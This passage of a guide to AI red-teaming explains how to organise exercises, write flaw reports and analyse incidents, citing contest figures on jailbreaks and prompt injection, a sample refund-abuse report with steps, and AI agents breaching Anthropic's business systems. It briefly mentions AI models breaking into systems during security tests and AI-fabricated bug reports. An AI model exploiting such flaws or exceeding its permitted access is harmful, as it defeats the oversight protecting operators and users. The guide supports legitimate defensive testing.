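| CAMLIS conference, 2024 | About 40 | Six categories of risk in office software | Reportedly 139 new ways past safeguards, with no official report |
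| Singapore, 2024 | 54 in person, 308 online | Cultural bias in everyday use | Judges accepted 3,222 of 5,313 submissions |
| Agent contest, 2025 | Not given | 44 harmful actions by agents | 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts |
| Hidden-instruction contest, published 2026 | 464 | Harm from prompt injection in 41 scenarios | 8,648 successes in 272,000 attempts |
| Singapore, 2026 | Over 80 | Leaked data in simulated applications | Early observations, then a full report |

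A good question for the online shop would be whether a customer can persuade the chatbot to grant an undeserved refund or reveal a stranger's address. Customers understand the question, and the shop can check the answer in its own records.

### Getting the developer's agreement

Developers don't always reply to requests for permission. For their 2026 study of red-teaming instructions, Feffer and colleagues asked several companies for permission to attack their closed models, got no reply and left those models out. They mostly used models whose published licences allow this kind of testing, a sensible fallback for organisers who can't get an agreement.

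The agreement should specify exactly what participants will attack. At DEF CON in 2023, some companies supplied research models with little safety training, while others supplied complete systems with extra protections. The organisers admit this made the results hard to analyse. A developer who brings an unprotected model may learn more but look worse in the results.

The organiser should also state who will know which model is which. The Singapore organisers hid the models behind codenames so that participants' opinions of a company wouldn't influence them. That is good practice during the event, but the DEF CON data also lacked developer labels, so outsiders can't use it to hold a particular company to account. The organiser should keep a record of which codename refers to which model and agree in advance when to publish it.

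Kennedy and colleagues describe an exercise at CAMLIS, a conference on machine learning in security, where developers had to apply to have their systems tested and the organisers chose four. This guarantees that the developers cooperate, but those with the most to hide probably don't apply. The results therefore can't show how secure such software is in general.

If participants will attack AI agents, the agents' tools should be simulated. The organisers of the 2025 agent contest, which ran from 8 March to 6 April, used simulated tools, according to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025). The contest's sponsors included the UK AI Security Institute, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

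### Recruiting participants

NIST's pilot accepted any US resident aged 18 or over. The organisers specifically invited lawyers, ethicists and policymakers as well as security and AI specialists. The highest scorers went on to the in-person exercise at CAMLIS, where they attacked products such as a video generator and a program that answers questions about documents. Selecting people by their scores in the open round gives someone without a technical CV a fair chance. But it also favours people with a lot of free time, and skill at getting a model to reveal plot endings may not help in attacking office software.

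IMDA recruited participants for their knowledge of their own countries. It asked a partner institute in each country to find experts in fields such as linguistics, sociology and cultural studies, and 54 came to Singapore in November 2024. Two weeks earlier, they had met online to share examples of bias and choose the three kinds that mattered most in their countries. The Indian participants chose caste and the South Koreans chose physical appearance, neither of which was on the organisers' list of nine categories. The Vietnamese pointed out that age bias in their country often favours older people. Organisers who wait until the day of the event to consult participants will miss most of this local knowledge.

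The tools can exclude people too. CSET's *Revisiting AI Red Teaming* (2024) reports that all the participants at DEF CON in 2024 used Inspect. Using that framework usually requires some Python. The 2024 event gave a more realistic picture of professional evaluation than the 2023 one, but it was probably less welcoming to people who had never programmed.

A breakdown of results by participants' expertise would be useful, but none of these exercises appears to have published one, even though several deliberately recruited mixed groups. IMDA says its 2026 participants had backgrounds in fields including AI research, cybersecurity and linguistics, but that doesn't show which group found more.

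HackerOne's *Inside the AI Red Teaming CTF* describes a contest with more than 200 players, in which about a third solved every task and many solved very few. Among active players, about 98% completed the introductory task and 34% completed the last one. HackerOne, which runs security testing programmes, sees a skills gap that training could help close. That may be right, but some of the players who solved few tasks might have been busy or lost interest.

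Organisers could easily fill this gap by asking people at registration whether they have worked in security, trained a model or tested a chatbot before, then reporting attempts, successes and time spent for each group. Time spent matters because one group might have more successes only because its members tried for longer.

### Pay, consent and support

People who test a model for prejudice against their own group may notice things others miss, but they also have to read insults about themselves. For *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) studied 20 students and graduates of universities outside Seoul, whom many South Koreans regard as less able than people from the capital's prestigious universities. Each had 45 minutes to get a familiar chatbot to express this prejudice.

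Participants made 82 attempts. They rated 52 as successful, 16 as failed and 14 as too ambiguous to judge. Because they judged their own attempts, the 63% success rate isn't comparable with rates from contests that use other judges. Many attacks drew on participants' own experience. For example, a private tutor built a scenario around parents who want only graduates of prestigious universities to teach their children.

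Many participants valued the work. They were proud of successful attacks, felt they were protecting people like them, and learned about risks they had only vaguely heard of. Fourteen of the 20 wanted more time.

The same session also raised participants' distress and negative feelings by about one standard deviation of the individual changes, a large effect by the usual convention. Participants became more conscious of stigma and thought less well of their group's standing. Five had reactions that worried the researchers enough to recommend follow-up support. One person whose attacks all failed still felt ashamed of having repeatedly tried to get a chatbot to agree that people like them were inferior.

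The study had no comparison group, so it can't separate the effect of attacking the model from the effect of reading its replies or thinking about discrimination for 45 minutes. Kim and colleagues measured feelings just before and just after the task, and nobody later reported lasting distress. But they had excluded seven applicants who showed signs of trauma, so an open event without screening might do more harm.

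Their safeguards are a good model for other organisers:

- The advertisement warned about offensive content, and the researchers explained the risks again before asking for consent.
- Participants could stop at any time and still receive full pay. One stopped ten minutes early.
- Researchers trained in counselling psychology watched for distress and could end the session.
- After the task came at least five minutes of rest, with an optional breathing exercise, followed by an interview and a debriefing.
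- Everyone received contact details for free counselling.

The researchers paid participants $38 for a session of two to two and a half hours, or about $15 to $19 an hour. The pay didn't depend on success, which is important because someone who earns money only for getting offensive replies has a reason to continue when they should stop.

Most large events pay participants through prizes. The organisers of DEF CON's 2024 exercise paid out $7,400 of a $10,000 fund, an average of about $15 for each of the 495 participants. The 2025 agent contest had $171,800 in prizes, or less than $3 per successful attack. It rewarded speed and being first to break a model, as well as the number of successful attacks, to give people with different skills a chance of winning. Prizes are reasonable for people who enjoy competing and know they may earn nothing, but they are a poor way to pay a linguist or a member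 of a stigmatised group whom the organiser has asked for help. Those people should get a fixed fee that also covers training and breaks, and the organiser can add prizes to it.

NIST's plans required its research protection office to approve any test involving people before NIST enrolled participants. A small company probably has no such office, but it could ask a university partner to review its plan. Online events need more care because nobody can see when a participant is upset. The organiser could limit how long each person works per day, provide a contact who answers quickly, and keep the most distressing topics for supervised sessions.

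Judges need breaks and support too. Although AI models carried out all the attacks in the study by Feffer and colleagues, the researchers who reviewed the output still had to read accounts of murder, abuse and self-harm.

### Writing the instructions

The most detailed figures on how instructions affect results come from Feffer and colleagues, who simulated 22,500 attacks and kept 20,812 after removing cases in which a model failed to respond properly. Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions contained examples and 14.4% when they didn't. The success rate was 15.1% when the instructions contained definitions of harm and 18.7% when they didn't.

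The researchers took instructions from five real exercises and had a model rewrite them for different risks, which left the examples and definitions as they were. The study therefore compares different organisations' instructions, which also varied in tone, structure and rules. Any of these differences could explain part of the gap, so the results don't show that organisers should add examples and delete definitions. The results for length have the same weakness. Short and long instructions had success rates of 18.0% and 19.2%, against 14.9% for those in between.

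The researchers deliberately varied how precisely the instructions named the risk. Naming a broad area gave a success rate of 18.3%, a narrower category 16.1% and one specific harm 17.3%. The differences were small, and the pattern varied by type of harm. The broadest wording worked best for physical harm, perhaps because models have stronger safeguards against well-known dangers. The most specific wording worked best for psychological harm, with a success rate of 22.7%.

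The attackers were also language models, and Feffer and colleagues suggest that a definition of harm may trigger a model's safety training and make it refuse. A human volunteer has no such training and may need the definition to know what to look for. A higher success rate is also not always better, because if 50 people copy the same example, the organiser records 50 successes but learns of only one flaw.

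Until someone repeats the experiment with people, the following advice seems reasonable:

1. Include a worked example, but take it from another subject. Kim and colleagues gave participants templates about unrelated situations so as not to steer them. Participants found these helpful but wanted examples closer to their task. An organiser could keep a few closer ones for people who are stuck.
2. Define success in a sentence or two, and give judges the same definition. The Singapore organisers also showed participants a "wrong" and a "right" prompt, which made the difference between an attack and ordinary use much clearer.
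3. Set aside time for open exploration, since people tend to stick to the harms on a list. NIST's questionnaire asked red teamers whether they had caused harmful results outside the assigned scenario.
4. Include the same written scope that any tester needs.
5. Try the instructions on a few people who weren't involved in writing them.
6. Publish the instructions with the results. Feffer and colleagues reviewed 228 earlier exercises and methods and found that some reports don't describe their instructions at all. Nobody can tell whether such an exercise found few problems of some kind because they were rare or because no one was looking for them.

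A large event could also test whether examples change the number of distinct flaws participants find, an experiment that is still missing. The organiser would randomly give half the participants a version with examples and the other half an otherwise identical version without them. Any clear difference between the halves would probably be due to the examples. With only 40 participants, though, a few very skilled people in one half could hide a real effect or create a false one.

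### Collecting and judging the attempts

At DEF CON 2023, judges accepted 76% of the submissions that claimed a maths error, 61% of those about geography and 45% of those about law, according to ITPro Today. These percentages are not attack success rates, which have to include failed attempts. Participants chose which conversations to submit, and made only 2,702 submissions from more than 17,000 conversations.

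Suppose participants had tried to elicit a maths error in 1,000 conversations and had submitted 160 of them. If the judges accepted 76% of those submissions, about 122 conversations, or 12% of the total, would count as successes. The real rate for maths could be higher or lower, because participants may have submitted a different share of their maths conversations and may have overlooked some errors. A conversation could also contain several attempts, since the average length was almost ten messages.

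So the 76% measures how often judges agreed with participants who thought they had succeeded. This is the participants' precision, in the sense used for a scanner's judge. The gap between maths and law may exist only because people recognise a wrong sum more easily than a wrong statement of law.

Singapore's figures have the same problem. Judges accepted 1,335 of 2,209 submissions in person and 1,887 of 3,104 online, or about 61% overall. At the in-person event, they accepted 49% in English and 67% in the regional languages. IMDA takes this as a sign that safeguards may be weaker outside English, but warns that participants' language skills could have affected the result. The judges could also have affected it, because IMDA's staff scored the English submissions while a different judge from each country scored those in that country's language. If the national judges were more lenient, or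 better at noticing local prejudice, the regional acceptance rate would be higher even if the models behaved the same in every language.

The scoring rules also influence what participants submit. In Singapore, a success with one prompt earned three points and a success with three prompts earned only one point, because the organisers wanted short examples for building automatic tests. Unsurprisingly, 86% of the successes took a single prompt. These results show that one prompt is often enough, but not what patient testers would have found in a longer conversation.

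The simplest solution is for the software to record every attempt. Gray Swan (2025), which ran the agent contest, reports 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts against 22 models, a success rate of about 3.4%. The contest appears to be the largest prompt-attack contest of 2025 or 2026 with published figures. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a newer three-week bounty on prompt injection as the largest AI red-teaming challenge to date, but doesn't give the number of participants or attempts.

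*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar rate from a contest in which attackers hid instructions in material that agents read. The 464 participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded, or about 3.2%. Such low rates don't mean that the agents were safe, since the average participant succeeded about 19 times in nearly 600 attempts.

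Events without such software can ask participants how many attacks they tried, how many worked and whether it was obvious when one worked, as NIST did in its questionnaire for red teamers. People will forget some failed attacks, but a rough count is much better than none.

Judging can take more work than the event itself. IMDA calls it the most difficult part of the project. Judges at the in-person event struggled to finish in time, and some wanted a scale instead of a choice between "harmful" and "not harmful". One borderline case involved a man from the Indian state of Bihar who was looking for a partner. A participant objected that the model had suggested only cities in Bihar. The organisers thought the answer might be ordinary, since many people there look for a partner from their own region.

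Some participants asked which of two groups was more likely to commit a crime, and the model picked one. IMDA acknowledges that the model may have picked that group only because it was mentioned first. A judge can check by reversing the order and asking again several times. If the model always picks whichever group comes first, the answer is not evidence of bias against either group.

NIST's judges also had trouble deciding whether an application had broken its rules. In their first set of decisions, they answered "yes" 185 times, "no" 445 times and "unable to determine" 111 times. The set that NIST lists as calibrated has 49 "yes" and 218 "no" answers. Leaving out the undecided cases, the share of violations was 29% in the first set and 18% in the calibrated one. The calibrated set is smaller, so its mix of conversations may explain part of the drop. Both sets also include ordinary use and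 scripted tests, so neither percentage measures how often the red teamers succeeded.

An organiser can avoid many of these arguments by choosing a question with a checkable answer. Singapore's second challenge, in January 2026, asked over 80 participants from 14 countries to extract hidden text from simulated applications, and a participant succeeded by producing the right text. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) describes someone who needed more than an hour and 58 techniques to get the text in English, but got it from the same application with one simple question in Khmer.

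The example covers only one person and one application. Practice may have helped if that person tried English first, and chance may have too, since IMDA found that the same prompt could fail once and work the next time. The pattern may still hold more widely. In GovInsider's *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk* (2026), IMDA's officials say that safety often gets worse outside English, partly because chatbots have too little training data in regional languages. A bank or shop that serves customers in several languages should therefore test its chatbot in each one. But a hidden word can't replace every human judgement, since no such word could have revealed the stereotype in the prison dialogue.

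### Reporting back and checking for fixes

Organizers should tell participants what the judges decided, what the developer plans to do and when to expect news. They should publish the instructions, the number of attempts and the judging rules. The case for publishing the attacks is less clear. Dziemian and colleagues released 95 attacks that had worked on a model from Alibaba's Qwen family but not on any of the closed models in the contest. Researchers can study these with little risk to users of the closed models, but people who run the affected Qwen model are still exposed.

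No public account appears to show which flaws the eight developers fixed after DEF CON 2023, though the organisers released the conversations and suggested that developers use them as a benchmark. The prize money in 2024 shows that the organisers valued some of the reports, but not that anyone changed OLMo as a result.

Less is known about the CAMLIS exercise. According to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, participants found 139 new ways to get past safeguards, but the US government never published the results, reportedly for political reasons. The four developers may have received the results privately and fixed everything, but outsiders can't tell, and other companies with similar products can't learn from the findings.

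NIST published a report on its pilot. Five organisations submitted seven applications, according to *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025). The report gives example scores for applications identified only as A, B and C, so outsiders can't test whether those applications improved. In Singapore, IMDA planned to turn the 2024 results into automatic tests, and after the 2026 challenge it recommended protections designed for each language. There seems to be no public record of which developers adopted them.

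Repeating a contest gives some evidence of progress. The hidden-instruction contest has run several times since late 2025, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report*. A falling attack success rate would be encouraging, but it wouldn't show that a particular flaw was gone, because the models, scenarios and participants can all change between rounds.

A more direct check is to save the successful attacks and rerun each one several times on the repaired system, along with a few new variations. The variations matter because a developer can block the exact wording of an attack without fixing the weakness. The organiser could publish a short table that lists each flaw as fixed, partly fixed, not fixed or accepted as a risk, with the date of the last test. The developer should agree to this before the event, when it still needs the organiser's help.

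The shop can do this more easily than most because it controls the payment software. If 40 customers spend a Saturday on the test copy and six of them get a refund they aren't owed, a developer can tighten the limit on Monday, rerun the six conversations and invite those customers to try again.

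## Reporting flaws and analysing incidents

A flaw report is a written account of a weakness that lets the system's owner reproduce and fix it. Customers who find a flaw in the shop's test copy have little to explain, because the developer can read their conversations afterwards. Most other people have to describe the flaw to an owner who didn't see it happen and may have hundreds of reports to read. If the weakness has already caused harm, someone also has to work out what happened, often from accounts that disagree.

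### What a useful report contains

The maintainers of curl, a free program that transfers data over the internet, have read more than a thousand reports of security flaws. They ask reporters to begin with a short, human-written paragraph describing the problem and the harm it could do. Someone who can't write that paragraph probably doesn't understand the flaw well enough yet. The maintainers also want the version, a way to trigger the problem and, if possible, a suggested fix. Reporters should read the documentation first, because many people report behaviour that it already describes.

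A report about an AI system also needs to state how many times the attack was tried and how many times it worked. Otherwise, an owner who tries it once without success may close the report without fixing a real flaw.

Suppose a tester discovers that the shop's £30 limit applies to each refund instead of each order. A short report might look like this, with all details invented:

| Part | What the tester writes |
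|---|---|
| Summary | A customer can get several £30 refunds on one order without staff seeing any of them. |
| System | Test copy of the support chatbot, version 14, on 28 November 2026, using a fake account. |
| Steps | Sign in and ask about a delivered order worth £240. Say that one item was damaged and accept a £30 refund. In the same conversation, say that a second item was damaged too. Check the fake payment service's records. |
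| Expected result | The second refund goes to a member of staff for approval. |
| Actual result | The payment software approves it automatically. |
| Tries | 20 new conversations. The chatbot requested a second refund in 8, and the payment software approved all 8. In the other 12, the chatbot refused. |
| Harm | In one conversation I carried on until I had the whole £240. |
| Evidence | All 20 conversations, with the matching payment records. |
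| Not tested | The daily cap, separate conversations about one order, the live chatbot. |
| Possible fix | Add up earlier refunds on the order before applying the limit. |

The most useful detail is that the payment software approved all eight requests. From this, the developer can tell that the fault is in ordinary code and confirm it without the chatbot by sending two £30 requests for the same order. If the reporter had written only that the chatbot was too generous, the developer might have spent days rewording its instructions.

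The owner can also use the success rate to decide how many times to try before giving up. If the chatbot requests a second refund 40% of the time, six tries have about a 95% chance of producing at least one. But 20 conversations don't measure the rate very precisely. The true rate could be as low as 19%, in which case the owner would need about 15 tries for the same chance.

### Whom to tell, and when to publish

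Reporters usually tell the owner privately, agree on a date and publish after the fix. Publishing straight away helps attackers, but users and other developers stay unaware of the problem if the reporter never publishes. If the owner doesn't answer, the reporter can set a deadline, often 90 days in conventional security. Even then, the reporter can describe the kind of attack without giving its exact wording.

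The report should go to whoever can fix the flaw. For the refunds, that is the shop, not the company that supplies its model. Looking up the address each time helps, because it may have changed. Anthropic (2026) says it has closed its older disclosure programme and now takes reports through its bug bounty, which pays for them, or through a direct form. The curl project moved its reports off the platform HackerOne at the end of January 2026 and moved them back a month later.

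Some flaws don't need secrecy. Since 26 October 2026, curl has asked people to report flaws of low or medium severity in public, and to keep only high and critical ones private. More than 90% of its recent reports were below high severity. The maintainers hope outsiders will help check and fix these flaws, and accept that attackers will get a little more time to exploit them. This is a reasonable trade-off for a project with many skilled readers. The shop has few outsiders who would help with its code, so a public list of its refund flaws would mostly benefit fraudsters.

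Reporters and owners may also disagree about whether something is a vulnerability. curl's maintainers fixed one bug but refused to list it in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, because an attack required a series of very unlikely conditions. The reporter took the dispute to MITRE, which agreed with the maintainers in June 2026, more than four months later. A reporter in this position should consider what a listing would achieve once the bug is fixed.

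#### When several developers have the same flaw

Many parties share responsibility for fixing a weakness in a shared component or a jailbreak that works on several models. Matthews (2026), in *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'*, reports that the company Alt Security found dozens of flaws in software built around the Model Context Protocol, a standard Anthropic introduced to connect AI assistants to other systems. The software's makers had released fixes for the five flaws that Alt Security had publicly identified, but many of those it had reported privately were still unfixed.

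The case shows that private reporting can leave users exposed for a long time without their knowing. It doesn't establish that publicity gets flaws fixed, since Alt Security may have published those five because fixes were ready, or may have reported them earlier.

Someone reporting a flaw that affects several companies should first find out whether the fault is in a component they share or in the way each company uses it. One fix may be enough if the fault is in the component, but if the companies have made separate mistakes, each needs its own report. It also helps to give all the companies the same publication date, since the first to publish a fix may reveal the flaw to attackers who can use it against the others.

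A jailbreak that works on one company's model may also work on others, but testing them all could mean attacking some without permission. It is safer for the reporter to describe what happened on the one model, say that others may be vulnerable, and ask that model's developer to pass on the warning.

### Permission and legal risk

A safe harbour is a promise not to punish testers who follow certain rules. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) calls on AI companies to offer two kinds. A legal safe harbour would protect good-faith research in the public interest from some legal liability, if the researchers followed established practices for disclosing flaws. A technical safe harbour would protect their accounts from bans, which can end a project just as a lawsuit can. Researchers need this protection because a company's monitoring software can flag red teaming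 as abuse.

The most important condition in the proposal concerns who decides what counts as good faith. Meta and Anthropic reserved that decision for themselves at the time. Longpre and colleagues objected that testers can't rely on a promise if the company they are testing alone decides whether it applies. Companies might reply that they need some discretion to stop criminals from posing as researchers. An independent reviewer could address both concerns but would need funding.

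In 2025, Longpre and a larger group went further in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, proposing standard flaw reports, disclosure programmes with a wide scope and legal protection, and shared infrastructure for passing a report to every developer it might affect. Such infrastructure would help someone who finds a jailbreak that may work on several models.

A company can only waive its own rights. The shop can promise not to sue a tester, but it can't stop its model supplier from closing the tester's account or make promises on behalf of its payment service. A promise about security flaws also may not cover someone who tests for bias or bad medical advice. Testers should read the current wording, save a dated copy, and ask in writing about anything unclear. They may not get an answer, as Feffer and colleagues found when they asked for permission to test closed models, and they shouldn't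 treat the lack of a reply as permission.

#### The dispute between Anthropic and Cathedral

A bug bounty permits testing under certain conditions. For example, Anthropic requires testers to create accounts with an email address from HackerOne so that it can recognise them, and it doesn't pay for reports without enough detail to reproduce the problem.

In October 2026, Anthropic and the startup Cathedral disagreed publicly about a test under this programme. Former members of the US government's Department of Government Efficiency founded Cathedral, which sells AI security tools. According to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese summary of Washington Post reporting, Cathedral's AI agents got into Anthropic's systems through flaws in another company's business software and reached meeting records, salary and job offer details, and internal messages about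 advanced models.

Anthropic accused Cathedral of not fully following the bounty's rules and of not truthfully disclosing everything it had done inside the systems. Cathedral said in its defence that it had accessed as little data as possible, in line with good practice in security research. Alex Stamos, a security executive who read the draft report at the Post's request, thought the researchers had found a significant problem and that Anthropic could have managed its software suppliers better.

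Stamos's view supports the finding, but Cathedral may still have broken the rules in proving it. Published accounts of the dispute don't identify the rule in question or include a full log of what the agents did, so outsiders can't tell whether it did.

According to Anthropic, Cathedral turned to the business software after days of failing to break into Anthropic's own. A change of target like this is a good time to reread the scope, especially since the new target may belong to someone else. Testers should also stop at the first harmless proof of access. For instance, listing file names without opening any files may be enough to show that salary records are exposed. Sending a complete log with the report makes it much easier to answer an accusation later.

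### What reports cost the people who receive them

curl opened its bug bounty in April 2019. Over the next seven years or so, it paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities, which is cheap for a program with perhaps thirty billion installations. In most of those years, more than 15% of reports turned out to describe a real vulnerability. In 2025, the share fell below 5%, largely because people were submitting plausible reports that AI had made up.

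If 15% of reports describe real vulnerabilities, the maintainers read about seven reports for each one they find. At 5%, they read 20. If each report took two hours to check, finding one vulnerability would take about 13 hours at 15% and 40 hours at 5%. Triage, which means sorting reports by whether they are real and how urgent they are, then leaves less time for repairs.

In May 2025, curl announced that reporters would have to declare whether they had used AI, and that it would immediately ban anyone who submitted worthless AI output (quoted in Willison, 2025). At the time, curl had not received a single valid report made with AI help. According to curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg, whose account appears in LWN, a news site about Linux and free software, people admitted to using AI in the first three or four reports and then stopped admitting it. Anyone banned could open a new account the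 next day. Public shaming worked a little better, but not well enough, and curl ended the bounty in January 2026.

The reports then got much better. Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), written in April, puts the share of reports that were confirmed back at 15–16%, even though almost every report now involved AI. Reports were arriving about twice as fast as in 2025, when the rate was already more than double that of earlier years. People from over 25 other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg they were seeing the same trend.

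Better reports didn't reduce the workload, because the maintainers can close a false report once they have disproved it, but a real one needs a fix, a test and a public explanation. By the middle of the year they were getting more than one report a day, and Stenberg was worried about the team's health. Throughout July, they accepted vulnerability reports only from customers with paid support contracts.

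The latest figures come from a batch of reports that curl's maintainers had asked for. In early November, a free scanning service that Anthropic runs for open-source projects sent them 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email. They confirmed five, or 11%. Another 36 were ordinary bugs that were still worth fixing, three weren't bugs, and one was so wrong that its suggested fix would have created the vulnerability it reported. The maintainers may reconsider taking part if the findings stay this minor. But they can't simply ignore such tools, because in September a researcher at Anthropic used the same service to find one of curl's worst vulnerabilities in years.

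A beginner with an AI assistant can now produce a detailed report in minutes. The report may well describe a real bug, but someone still has to spend time deciding whether the bug matters.

### Ways to reduce the cost

curl's maintainers suspected that money attracted bad reports. That explanation is incomplete, since Ruby, Node and Rails also paid bounties and saw no comparable rise over the same period. Reports did fall off for a few weeks after curl stopped paying. The larger wave that followed came without any reward, so ending a bounty is no guarantee of a smaller workload. The improvement in quality probably owes more to better AI tools, because other projects noticed it too.

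| Remedy | What it does well | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Required evidence | Exposes invented flaws, gives developers a test for the fix | AI can now write the demonstration, and a real bug may still be trivial |
| Reputation scores | Helps busy teams to read proven reporters first | Most of curl's reporters are new to the project, and bad ones can open new accounts |
| Deposits | Makes mass submission expensive | Payments across borders are complicated, and some honest reporters won't or can't pay |
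| Paid triage | Takes the sorting away from developers | Costs money, and the developers still have to make the repairs |

Requiring evidence in flaw reports is the best place to start. It adds little work for honest reporters, because they need the evidence anyway to be sure the flaw is real.

A reporter's reputation is more useful for deciding which reports to read first than which to reject. A pharmacist who reports a dangerous answer about doses may never have filed a report before and may never file another. A system that ignores newcomers would miss reports from people who know things the security team doesn't.

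Whether a deposit is fair depends on which findings qualify for a refund. If curl had taken £10 for each finding in the November batch and refunded only confirmed vulnerabilities, the reporter would have lost £400, compared with £40 if it had refunded anything worth fixing. curl considered charging reporters but decided against it, partly because of the work of handling payments and disputes.

Paying people to sort reports made more sense when most reports were false. curl's bottleneck is now the work that comes after sorting, and Stenberg has asked companies that use curl to pay for more developers. A bank that receives hundreds of false reports about its chatbot might still benefit from paying someone to sort them.

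The shop could put the parts of the sample report into an online form and have the returns team read the submissions. The team doesn't need to understand the model to check whether a refund appears in the payment records and whether the customer was owed it. The developer would then see only the reports that passed this check or that the team couldn't judge.

### Working out what happened in an incident

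Analysing an incident takes patience with sources more than technical skill. The Cathedral dispute is a good exercise because the two sides agree on only some of the facts.

The analyst first collects accounts and traces where each got its information. *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) and 凤凰网 both rely on the Washington Post, so they count as one source for the facts they share, however many other sites repeat them. The documents worth looking for are Cathedral's report, Anthropic's full statement, the bounty rules on the day of the test, and an account from the maker of the business software.

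Headlines are a poor basis for an incident record. *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) attributes its claim to a report, but someone copying the headline into a database could easily leave out "Report Says". Matthews's headline mentions flaws in "Anthropic tech", so someone who recorded only the headline could blame Anthropic for flaws in other companies' software. The researchers did not report a breach of Anthropic's own systems.

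Next, the analyst lists the claims separately and notes who makes each one:

| Claim | Who makes it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Cathedral reached some of Anthropic's internal systems | Both | Agreed |
| It got in through another company's software | Both | Agreed |
| This took less than 12 hours | Cathedral | Anthropic says that days of failed attempts on its own software came first |
| The agents did not reach model weights or users' conversations with the models | Anthropic | Not independently confirmed |
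| Nobody else exploited the flaws | Anthropic | It has found no evidence that anyone did |
| Cathedral broke the bounty's rules | Anthropic | Disputed |
| The flaws show a serious national security problem | Cathedral | A judgement, which Anthropic considers exaggerated |

Both companies have something to gain, since Cathedral sells security tools to the US government and to businesses, and Anthropic wants customers to trust it with their data. A claim is therefore more believable when it hurts the company making it. Anthropic's confirmation that outsiders got in is strong evidence, but its assurance about what they didn't reach needs more support.

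#### The timeline and the steps of the attack

Putting events in order often resolves an apparent contradiction. Cathedral's 12 hours and Anthropic's several days could both be right if Cathedral started counting when the agents turned to the business software. A timeline also helps identify what remains unexplained. Anthropic told the Post that its monitoring "flagged some of Cathedral's activity before they reported it" and that it cut off access the same day, which could mean the day of the alert or the day of the report. If it was the latter, the agents may have kept their access for some time after the alert.

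The analyst can then match each step to MITRE ATLAS, whose techniques would also apply to an attack on the shop. Getting in through a flaw in business software probably fits Exploit Public-Facing Application, if the software was reachable from the internet. Reading internal messages and meeting records fits Data from Information Repositories. Both techniques have counterparts in ATT&CK. AI agents carried out this attack, but they broke into ordinary software, so defences against prompt injection would probably not have stopped them.

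Analysts should give a level of confidence and a reason for each conclusion. An analyst might have high confidence that the intrusion happened, moderate confidence that it did not affect the model weights, and low confidence about whether Cathedral broke the rules. Saying what would change these ratings also helps. For example, the full text of the rules and a complete activity log could mostly settle whether Cathedral broke the rules.

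Before sharing the analysis, the analyst should remove personal data, passwords and anything that would help someone repeat an attack on an unrepaired system. The analyst should also give the people and companies named in it a chance to correct mistakes, and show any later changes, with their dates, in the published version.

### Where to share an incident

Three public collections accept reports from outsiders. The AI Incident Database records harm and near misses involving AI, mostly from news articles. The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) focuses on weaknesses in models and systems. MITRE's AI Incident Sharing, launched in 2024, lets organisations warn others without publicly identifying themselves. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, also tracks AI incidents, largely through news reports.

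| Collection | Who may submit | Who checks | Best for |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Anyone, usually with a link to a published report | Its editors | Events that are already public |
| AI Vulnerability Database | Anyone, with evidence of the weakness | Its editors | Reproducible flaws that are safe to publish |
| MITRE AI Incident Sharing | Anyone, though it is meant mainly for affected organisations | MITRE, which anonymises what it shares with members | Incidents that a company wants to keep out of the news |
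| OECD monitor | It draws mainly on news reports | Partly automated, with summaries written by AI | Following news coverage across countries |

Editors can confirm that an article exists and that the entry describes it fairly, but they usually can't inspect the company's logs. If the shop lost £2,000 to repeated refunds, MITRE's scheme would be the most natural choice, because the shop has the logs and there may never be a news story. Once the shop has repaired the underlying flaw, it might also report it to AVID if the same mistake could occur in other chatbots.

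### Why counts of incidents mislead

The number of incidents in a database built from news reports is the product of several things:

recorded incidents = actual incidents × share noticed × share reported in the news × share added to the database

The number of entries in an incident database can rise while the number of incidents falls. Suppose 100 incidents happen in one year and 20% are recorded, which makes 20 entries. The next year only 80 happen, but journalists have become more interested and 40% are recorded, which makes 32. Entries have risen by 60% while incidents have fallen by 20%. Even a correct count of incidents wouldn't give the risk to each user, because many more people may be using AI in the second year.

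curl shows how strongly such counts depend on how hard people look. By May 2026 it had published 188 vulnerabilities in its whole history, and soon afterwards it expected at least 60 in 2026 alone. The code hadn't suddenly become that much worse. AI tools were finding old mistakes, and a commenter from another project, haproxy, described the same thing there, with some bugs more than ten years old.

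Incident totals also depend on what counts as one incident. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) is a single record about unauthorised access to three organisations' systems, while Anthropic's own assessment of its models' break-ins during security tests covered four cases. Much the same events could therefore add one, three or four to a total. The OECD's record has an AI-written summary and a warning not to present it as the organisation's official view, so an analyst should use it to find the original documents instead of citing it as proof.

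Databases are more dependable for finding examples. The shop could search them for cases of chatbots giving away money, read the ten closest and add any new trick to its list of threats. It can check whether a trick works without knowing how common it is.

People who sort incidents into categories may also disagree, and a simple percentage can hide how much. As an invented example, two volunteers each label 50 incidents as attacks or accidents. Each labels 10 as attacks, and they give the same label to 40 of the 50, which sounds like good agreement. But only five incidents are on both lists of attacks. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for the agreement they would reach by chance:

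kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

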